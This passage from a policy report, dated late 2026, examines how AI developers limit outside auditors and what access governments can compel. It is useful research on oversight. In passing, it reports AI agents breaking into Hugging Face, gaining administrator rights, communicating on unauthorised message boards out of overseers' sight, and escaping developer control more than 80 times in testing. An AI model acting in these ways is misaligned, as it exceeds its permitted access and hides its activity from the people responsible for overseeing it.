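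METR had earlier proposed also asking whether an incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement covered none of these questions, nor the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for preventing a repeat. Leaving out training was an important omission because OpenAI had said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

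The end date also weakened an answer within the scope. Agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held the message board by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July, so the agents could have changed or deleted messages first. METR thought this unlikely but couldn't check, because it had no transcripts from those days. An auditor can find this kind of problem before signing by asking who or what could have altered each important record, and when. The agreed dates are too narrow if they leave out any of that time.

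A limited scope can be reasonable, because a review of one method can finish in time to improve it and a review of the whole company probably can't. METR (2025) reports that when it reviewed how OpenAI had tested its open-weight model gpt-oss for misuse, the scope was "intentionally narrow" and OpenAI supplied guidelines on which recommendations would count. METR still made 17 recommendations.

An auditor can protect itself by publishing the questions it was not allowed to ask, as METR did in August. It can also ask for permission to follow evidence beyond the agreed dates or systems when it affects an agreed question.

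### Approved lists of staff

A developer that chooses which employees an auditor meets can choose people who know little or agree with management. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers asked to speak to staff who were studying the incident, interviewed nine of them in some depth, and found many of them forthcoming. OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research and Transluce in November were tighter, because the company selects or approves the staff they may speak to.

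Auditors can use the developer's records to identify people missing from its list of approved interviewees. If one engineer wrote most of the monitoring code and another authorized switching it off, the auditors should expect to meet both. They can also end each interview by asking who else they should see. If several people give the same name and the developer won't make that person available, the auditors can report that specific refusal.

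A fairer procedure would let the auditor choose whom to speak to from a staff directory, and let the developer object only in writing and with a reason. The developer might reasonably object because someone is on leave or is repairing a serious fault that week. It would have little basis for claiming that a conversation about a monitoring system would expose trade secrets to an auditor who already has the code.

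### Observers in the room

In October 2026, Reuters reported that AI companies and auditors were discussing whether employees should watch embedded teams work, to prevent leaks of intellectual property. Another proposal would bar someone embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time.

A developer's observer can see whether an auditor photographs a screen, but also which files the auditor opens and which questions come up repeatedly. If this information reaches the team being audited, the team can prepare its answers. Observers do more harm in interviews, because staff will speak less freely in front of them. Auditors can check for this by comparing what staff say in observed and private meetings, but only if the developer allows some private ones.

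Locked-down company devices and logs already provide much of the protection that an observer would. If the developer still wants someone present, that person could come from the security department, stay out of interviews, and report only suspected removal of data. The proposed ban on working for two companies at once has a better justification, since auditors can't forget one company's design when they work for its rival. But the ban would still have drawbacks, because few people can do this work, and someone who has seen two companies' monitoring systems is well placed to notice what one of them lacks.

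### Redaction and approval of the text

Redaction removes particular facts from a report. A right to approve the text gives the developer more control, because it can withhold consent until it likes the wording.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the broad scope and terms of the Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. METR's private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed figures about the transcripts, details of how the agents' computing environments reset themselves, and some context about how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property in each case.

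OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the researchers revised them for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They sent OpenAI several versions between 1 and 21 August and published on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account, which the researchers had not seen beforehand.

The report's first page has a "redaction summary statement", in which METR declares that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR had made a similar declaration about four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR, those companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. Such a statement is useful because readers can't judge a missing passage for themselves. They still have to trust the auditor's judgement, and the statement helps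 only if the auditor is free to omit it when it would be false.

Auditors can check whether a developer applies its reasons for redaction evenly. Suppose a draft contains 20 flattering and 20 unflattering passages with similar technical detail. If the developer removes two flattering passages and 12 unflattering ones, secrecy probably doesn't explain the difference. An auditor who records every redaction request and the reason for it can make this comparison without revealing what the passages said.

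A developer's approval of the text is harder to detect from outside, because the final version may contain no visible gaps, though METR disclosed in its gpt-oss review that a nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval of the post. A good remedy is to publish successive versions, as METR (2026) did with its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. After Anthropic agreed to change its report, METR released both the original and the updated review, with an appendix on the process and the differences.

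### The publication talks of October 2026

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters about the private talks. By 8 October, one person said, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

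Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

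The change over those three days rests on one anonymous source, so it's weak evidence of a change of policy. The companies' own statements are more informative. Anthropic's position is consistent with the terms it later gave METR, which include no veto. But Anthropic keeps the most control over new firms, which are in the weakest position to object, and it doesn't say how long the introductory period lasts. Accenture's Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, was still working out how it would report its findings.

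OpenAI's answer does not define "confidential". If the term covers everything non-public, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI can remove almost any finding based on internal evidence without approving any of the text. The answer also doesn't match some of OpenAI's recent practice. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August, they could not independently disclose redactions.

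Reuters also saw a contract under which evaluators need the company's consent to publish confidential information. Technology companies commonly impose this condition on the firms they work with, and it's reasonable for a supplier that has no duty to inform the public. An auditor's contract needs a narrower definition of confidential information. It also needs a deadline for the company's reply, because a developer can also block a finding by never answering.

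### Pressure on employees

Auditors often depend on staff to tell them which records exist. On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

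The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to an outside researcher to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour.

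#### The two accounts

Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, but says he had permission to discuss it with him and had removed company secrets. He also says OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt of being the leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

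Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that the three researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described in their public letter. Its spokeswoman later said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

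OpenAI has since referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has good reason to investigate a leaked model design, and disappearing messages make that harder. But the dismissed researchers would struggle to answer the accusation when OpenAI hasn't specified what they are accused of disclosing. One of their fears was that OpenAI would cut off METR, but it did not, and it included METR in the November pilots.

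#### What fear does to an audit

Even if the dismissals were justified, they can hinder auditors. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He had also raised concerns inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access to investigate the break-in. If employees stop speaking up, auditors may never find out what they should have requested. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies in which the three researchers urged the company to keep its promise of outside monitors.

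Fear is difficult to detect because a frightened employee and one with nothing to report may both say very little. An auditor can look for staff who used to answer freely and now send every question to the legal department, or who repeat the documents almost word for word. The auditor can also count how many people come forward unprompted. If nobody does in four months at a company with an active internal debate about safety, the auditor should mention that in the report.

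Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff interact with auditors. The rules should specify an approved private channel, because staff without one may use their own phones and break company policy. The rules should also specify what staff may discuss without asking first. Auditors can help by checking a tip against several records, so that the published finding doesn't reveal who supplied the tip. This works less well in a team of four, where everyone may know who was aware of the problem.

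#### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to the authorities or to someone inside the company, and a private auditor is usually neither. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law does not list external auditors among those recipients, so an engineer who tells METR about a faulty monitor can't assume that it applies.

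US federal trade secrets law has a similar gap. It protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It mainly protects reports made inside the organisation or to an authority, and protects public disclosure only under certain conditions. None of these laws clearly covers a conversation in which an employee explains that a test was badly designed but reports no breach, though auditors need many such conversations.

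The audit contract can cover these conversations instead. The developer can promise not to punish staff for answering an auditor's questions in good faith through the approved channel, and tell staff about the promise in writing. An employee might not be able to enforce a contract between two other parties, so the developer should put the same promise in its staff policy.

### The prospect of losing future access

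An auditor can worry about not being invited back even if the developer makes no threat. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in write in a footnote to their report that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They acknowledge that this concern influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but say they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

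In the same report, the researchers thank OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and answering their questions during a busy period. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI did supply far more data than it had at first, and it invited the researchers back twice, but a reader can't tell how much of the praise was tact. The findings were damaging to OpenAI, which is some reassurance that the researchers were candid. The Wall Street Journal credits the report with laying the groundwork for the first great national panic over AI safety.

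Self-censorship is the hardest kind of interference to measure because the auditor may do it before the developer sees a draft. An auditor could ask a colleague who will never work with the developer to summarize the same evidence, then compare the two summaries. A longer contract also helps. If a developer has promised access for the next three models and can withdraw it only for a security breach, the auditor risks less by criticizing the first model.

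### A test for legitimate limits

Developers have real secrets, and auditors sometimes ask for more than they need. Four questions help to separate protection from obstruction:

1. Did the developer state the limit before the audit began?
2. Does the limit protect a named interest and nothing else?
3. Can the auditor appeal to someone who doesn't answer to the managers under examination?
4. Does the published report disclose the limit?

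The second question needs care because almost anything inside an AI company can count as intellectual property. One way to check a limit on what auditors may publish is to think of an embarrassing fact they could still report under it. An auditor could report that staff ignored an alarm under a ban on publishing model architecture, but not under a ban on publishing non-public information.

The table applies the test to some of the limits described above.

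| Limit | Stated in advance | Confined to a named interest | Open to appeal | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's redactions in the Hugging Face report | Yes | No; OpenAI cited intellectual property but could remove anything non-public | None described; the two sides negotiated wording | Yes |
| The end date of 13 July | Yes | No; OpenAI chose the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face | None described | Yes |
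| The selected transcripts on the first two visits | No | No | None described, but the auditors' complaints led to fuller data | Yes |
| Anthropic's redactions of METR's work under the October agreement | Yes | Yes, in categories fixed in advance | None stated, but METR may criticise a redaction publicly | METR is free to do so |
| Anthropic's right to approve reports by new firms | Yes | No | Not stated | Not stated |

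OpenAI does best on disclosure, which matters most to readers of the report. A reader who knows about the end date can avoid drawing conclusions about what happened after it. If the auditor can't disclose a limit, readers can't allow for it, so a limit that fails the fourth question is a good reason to distrust a report even if it passes the other three.

An auditor who applies the test before signing can still negotiate changes based on the answers. Permission to disclose every limit is probably the easiest change to win, because a developer with good reasons for its limits has little to lose by agreeing. An outside appeal is harder to arrange during a short audit. Before a two-day visit, the developer and auditor would need to name the person who will decide appeals, and that person would have to answer within hours.

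## What access governments can compel

A government can order a developer to hand over documents or give access to a model, and can punish it for refusing. METR and Apollo Research, by contrast, had to negotiate with OpenAI for everything they received. The European Union has the broadest powers over AI models, but could not enforce them until August 2026. In the United States, state attorneys general have relied mainly on consumer protection law and subpoenas (legal orders to produce evidence).

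### The EU's power to demand documents and models

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, with exemptions for military and national security uses. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Enforcement begins in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

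The AI Office normally starts by using Article 91 of the Act to request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Office must first consult a board of member states (Future of Life Institute, *Article 92*), and may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its tests and safeguards. The Commission can then run the evaluation itself or appoint outside experts.

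Article 92 mentions source code and APIs, the interfaces through which programs query a model, but not weights, and a developer could have cited that omission to resist a request for them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explicitly covers the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. Access may also include everything the developer's own employees have. As written, this exceeds the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised.

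The Commission can also order a developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This keeps the test questions secret, as the enclave did in Google's double-blind pilot, but it weakens security somewhat, since session logs also help guard against theft of the weights. As a compromise, the Commission could keep the logs itself.

The regulation replaced a draft from March 2026. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) describes what the Future of Life Institute liked in the draft and what it thought was missing.

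| Subject | March draft | Final text of July |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, hosting infrastructure and employee-level access | Included | Included |
| Switching off the developer's logs | Included | Included, as far as integrity and confidentiality require |
| Experts' conflicts of interest | No duty to declare them | Each expert must declare interests |
| Removing an expert who loses independence | Uuk asked for a rule | The Commission may end the appointment |
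| Length of an evaluation | No minimum | No minimum |
| Versions without safeguards | Not named | Not named |
| Publication of findings | No rule | No rule |

The Commission kept the strong access powers and tightened the rules on experts. The list of access types omits model versions without safeguards, but it is open-ended and developers' employees often have such versions, so the omission probably matters less than it seems. The lack of a duty to publish is more serious, because the Commission could see more than any outside auditor has seen without telling the public anything about it.

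#### Refusal and its price

A developer has to give access by the Commission's deadline and without constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A rate limit that allowed only two runs of a long cyber test could well break this rule.

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a company for failing to provide access to a model, ignoring a request for documents, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether on purpose or through negligence. The fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion would risk up to €1.2 billion. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each new request for information or access restarts this period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

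In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. A large fine several years later would do little about a dangerous model that is about to go on sale. The Commission can order interim measures only before it opens formal proceedings. Uuk called that limit arbitrary because a danger may also emerge during a long investigation, but the final text kept it.

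The regulation's treatment of trade secrets would also improve a private audit contract. Once proceedings are open, the Commission can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim, document by document, and to describe in general terms what it has blacked out. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. By contrast, OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation allowed OpenAI to remove anything that was not already public.

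#### What the powers leave out

Neither Article 92 nor the regulation mentions searching a developer's offices or interviewing its staff. The AI Office can ask in writing who ignored an alarm, for example, but the company's lawyers will probably write the answers. An embedded evaluator has far weaker legal backing but may learn more about such things from informal conversations with staff.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This could exclude much of what happens during training and internal deployment. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the rules cover a model's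 whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The exclusion might not fully protect OpenAI, because some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The developer's argument is much stronger for a model that never leaves the company, so an auditor who wants to study one cannot count on help from the EU.

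### The first information requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Office asked about safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. In the second, it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. These companies had not published adequate summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office.

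Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

It is not entirely clear whether companies had to answer the requests. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under other parts of the Act, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer. Article 101 makes no such exception for general-purpose models, so a developer that ignored a request would be taking a considerable risk.

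Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. A few days later, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny, the Office had decided that the documents these two companies volunteered were insufficient. An unsatisfactory answer to a formal request would give the Office grounds for an evaluation under Article 92, but it does not appear to have started one by early December.

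The Commission may also need time to prepare, because the right to demand a model's weights is of limited use without somewhere secure to keep them. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself.

### Auditors whom the developer hires

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

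Signatories to the Code promise to have independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, and to give these evaluators suitable access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues based AL1 on their reading of this duty. Signatories also promise to give some outsiders free access after release, and not to retaliate against good-faith testers who follow certain disclosure rules.

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches early for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one. The first exception depends heavily on the developer's own tests, so a developer that has underestimated its model may wrongly conclude that it doesn't need an outside evaluation.

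The second exception depends on who counts as qualified, which the AI Office is working on. In July, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says that evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. These are the Office's current views and may change.

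If the Office disqualified every evaluator that accepts money or free model access from a developer, developers could more easily claim that they had found no suitable evaluator. A published list of accepted evaluators would make that claim easy to check.

For its own evaluations, the Commission must consider any contract an expert has had with an AI company over at least the previous 12 months, but a contract does not automatically exclude the expert. A developer can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may remove the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This gives developers much less control than OpenAI's right to approve the members of Transluce's team.

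### A legal definition of interference

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Article 37 obliges these companies to give auditors access to "all relevant data and premises", answer their questions, and refrain from "hampering, unduly influencing or undermining the performance of the audit".

The law covers much of what went wrong for auditors at OpenAI. Late records could hamper an audit, and pressure to soften a draft could unduly influence it. The platform must also help the auditor work effectively and on time, so the law doesn't require proof of bad faith for every obstacle. If auditors can't examine something, their report must explain why. A platform that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

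Article 37 also limits the auditor's financial ties to the platform. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, can't sell it such services for 12 months afterwards, and can't take a fee that depends on the result. Under a similar rule, Accenture's promotion of Anthropic's tools would at least raise questions about its independence as an auditor of Anthropic.

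The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Although the auditors had a right to see everything, some gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, where an independent opinion would have been most useful.

Enforcement can also be slow. In December 2025, two years after opening the case, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the access to public data that another article of the law requires. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time, so a ban on interference needs a quick way to settle disputes as well as a fine.

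Article 37 does not apply to AI developers as such, but an auditor can copy its wording into a contract. The developer would then be promising not to undermine the audit, and if it had invited the audit, it would find a refusal hard to explain.

### What American states require

Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits. Its SB 315 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Because the developer will choose the auditor, the two will still have to agree on much of the access. But the auditor should have more leverage, because a developer that withholds important records may not get the audit it legally needs. The auditor will have this leverage only if the developer can't find a more lenient firm.

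New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on the state instead of private auditors. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will assess the companies and report every year. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law gives an outside auditor no right to enter a company's premises or read its records.

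California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model's risks, but it does not give evaluators a right of access. A developer can comply by reporting that none were involved.

Two other California bills dealt more directly with auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. A certifier could have denied certification to a developer that refused access. AB 1405, introduced the same year, was mainly about auditors' conduct. It would have required auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report their misconduct, but it would not have required developers to give them access.

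President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### Federal agreements and powers

CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. In August 2024, its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements let CAISI work with classified knowledge that private auditors lack, for example about weapons. But a developer that dislikes the results can decline to share its next model, and CAISI cannot fine it for doing so.

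The accord that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September is also voluntary. It commits their companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator and to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News. If a signatory turned an auditor away, the auditor could complain publicly but probably could not sue.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can order a company to report in writing on how it operates, demand documents and testimony, and ask a court to enforce its demands. Reuters reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. If a developer had told customers that it monitored every internal agent, the FTC could demand records showing whether this was true. The agency generally keeps such material confidential while it investigates, so other auditors would not benefit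 soon.

### What a subpoena can demand

State attorneys general can also demand evidence without any special law on AI. Several of them subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over possible harm to users, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced on 24 August that the state had issued a subpoena under its law on deceptive trade practices.

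The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests. The table compares some of its demands with what METR and Redwood Research got by negotiation.

| Evidence | Outside researchers at OpenAI | Alabama's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the break-in | 1,196 transcripts by the third visit, and the agents' message board | Every document about the break-in and the tests that led to it, including drafts |
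| Staff | Interviews with nine people | Names of everyone involved, and of anyone who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing |
| Other incidents | Outside the agreed scope | All documents on other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models |
| Withheld material | OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the published report | Only legally privileged passages, with an explanation for each |
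| Missing records | The researchers had to find the gaps themselves | A list of lost or destroyed documents, with who destroyed them and why |

Someone at OpenAI must also sign an affidavit about the company's compliance, so a false answer can be traced to a named person. The duty to list missing documents would have been particularly useful to METR.

The subpoena is less well suited to evidence from AI agents. Alabama asks for each page as an image file with searchable text, on a CD-ROM, DVD or hard drive. A transcript of five million tokens would fill roughly 7,500 pages, and investigators would have to make sense of it without OpenAI's engineers at hand. The subpoena also doesn't provide for anyone to run new tests on the model.

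Compelled disclosure could also frighten the employees auditors depend on. Alabama asks for contact details of every employee who has raised a safety concern about model testing. Investigators have good reason to want those names, but staff may hesitate to write down concerns if they expect a state official to call them. The state could reduce this problem by first asking for the complaints without names.

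### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into incidents and risks involving the company's models.

Attorney General Rob Bonta was not satisfied with the response and sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of obstructing the inquiry. The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), states that OpenAI had supplied public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and no court has tested the allegation.

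If the complaint is accurate, the state got much less in seven weeks of trying to compel OpenAI than METR and Redwood got in six days on site with the company's consent. OpenAI had reason to treat them differently, because it could negotiate what METR published, whereas anything it gave Bonta might become evidence against it. A company can also object that a subpoena is too broad, and the state then has to persuade a judge.

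IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office during the inquiry that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times in testing. The count is OpenAI's own, and the incidents are not confirmed cyberattacks. Evidence of this kind was needed to determine whether the break-in was part of a broader pattern, a question METR's agreement had left out.

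#### What the lawsuit adds

In a lawsuit, each side can obtain evidence from the other through discovery. California's rules allow the state to question witnesses under oath and to inspect, test or sample electronically stored information. Bonta could therefore ask for OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which the assessors in the November pilots can't read. He could also ask for a technical expert to test a model, though OpenAI would surely object. A judge can order the company to comply and penalise it if it refuses.

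Discovery isn't a good substitute for an audit. It covers only what is relevant to the claims, it can take years, and a judge may restrict trade secrets to the lawyers and their experts. The state is also trying to win, so it has little reason to look for evidence that OpenAI's monitoring works. A developer that expects more lawsuits may not want anyone, including an invited auditor, to write a candid assessment that the other side could obtain.

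California's lawsuit against OpenAI claims unfair competition and public nuisance, both older and broader than any AI law. The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted only 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court also counted misleading statements to the public. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he considers risky and to change how it operates. The demand for operational changes matters most for auditors, because a court order or settlement could require regular outside checks.

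On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). An auditor with that power could refuse approval until it had seen everything it needed. But this is only a request, and OpenAI trains its models outside Florida. The Florida law in question provides for injunctions effective "throughout the state", according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*, so they may well have no force beyond it.

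### Britain and South Korea

Britain's AISI has tested more unreleased models than most auditors, but no statute entitles it to access. Developers cooperate partly because AISI is good at finding flaws, so its tests are useful to them. This voluntary arrangement has worked well so far, but it gives AISI little protection if a company loses interest or a finding threatens an important release.

Other British regulators have compulsory powers in their own fields. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the data protection regulator can issue an assessment notice that requires a company to admit the regulator's officials, show them documents and make staff available for interview. A company that refuses can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The power concerns personal data, so the regulator could use it to inspect training data that contains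 people's names and messages, but not to test whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

Article 40 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry demand materials from AI companies and investigate them if it receives a complaint or suspects a breach of certain duties, including the duty to manage the risks of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Its officials may enter a company's offices and examine books, documents and other items. The EU's rules for AI models include no such right of entry, but the Korean law does not explicitly provide for access to weights or training runs.

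In South Korea, a company that defies an order to stop or correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The government promised at least a year without fines while companies adjusted. A large developer that wanted to keep its secrets from officials could easily afford the fine, though ignoring a government order would still damage its reputation and its business in the country.

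Article 19 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI services requires providers to cooperate with inspections and, on request, to explain the source, scale and type of their training data and how their algorithms work. Few Western auditors get as much information about training data. The measures cover services offered to the public in China but not systems that a company only develops or uses internally, much the same gap as in the EU's definition.

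### Powers in force, used and proposed

The table is current as of early December 2026. "Used" means an authority has exercised the power, whether or not it obtained what it wanted.

| Authority or law | In force | Used | Only proposed or requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Requests for documents; evaluations with access up to the weights; fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover | Requests for information, August 2026 | A scoring system for evaluators whom developers hire |
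| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly audits of large platforms, with access to data and premises; ban on hampering auditors | Yearly audits; €120 million fine for X, partly over researchers' access | |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit duty starts in 2028 | | |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | | |
| State attorneys general | Subpoenas and lawsuits under general law | Alabama's and California's subpoenas; California's lawsuit | Florida's request for outside approval of new OpenAI models |
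| US federal government | FTC orders for documents and testimony; CAISI has no power to compel | FTC investigation; CAISI tests by agreement | |
| United Kingdom | Data protection inspections; AISI has no power to compel | AISI tests by agreement | |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Demands for materials; entry to offices; fines of up to 30 million won | At least a year without fines | |

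## How governments keep auditors out

Governments can use their power over AI companies to keep auditors out as well as to open company records. In 2026, the United States restricted which foreigners could use or test new American models. The restrictions applied even to the British institute that had tested many earlier models. Governments also use AI in their own armies and intelligence agencies, where few outsiders can check it. A treaty on AI would probably require governments to admit foreign inspectors as well.

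### Unpublished test results

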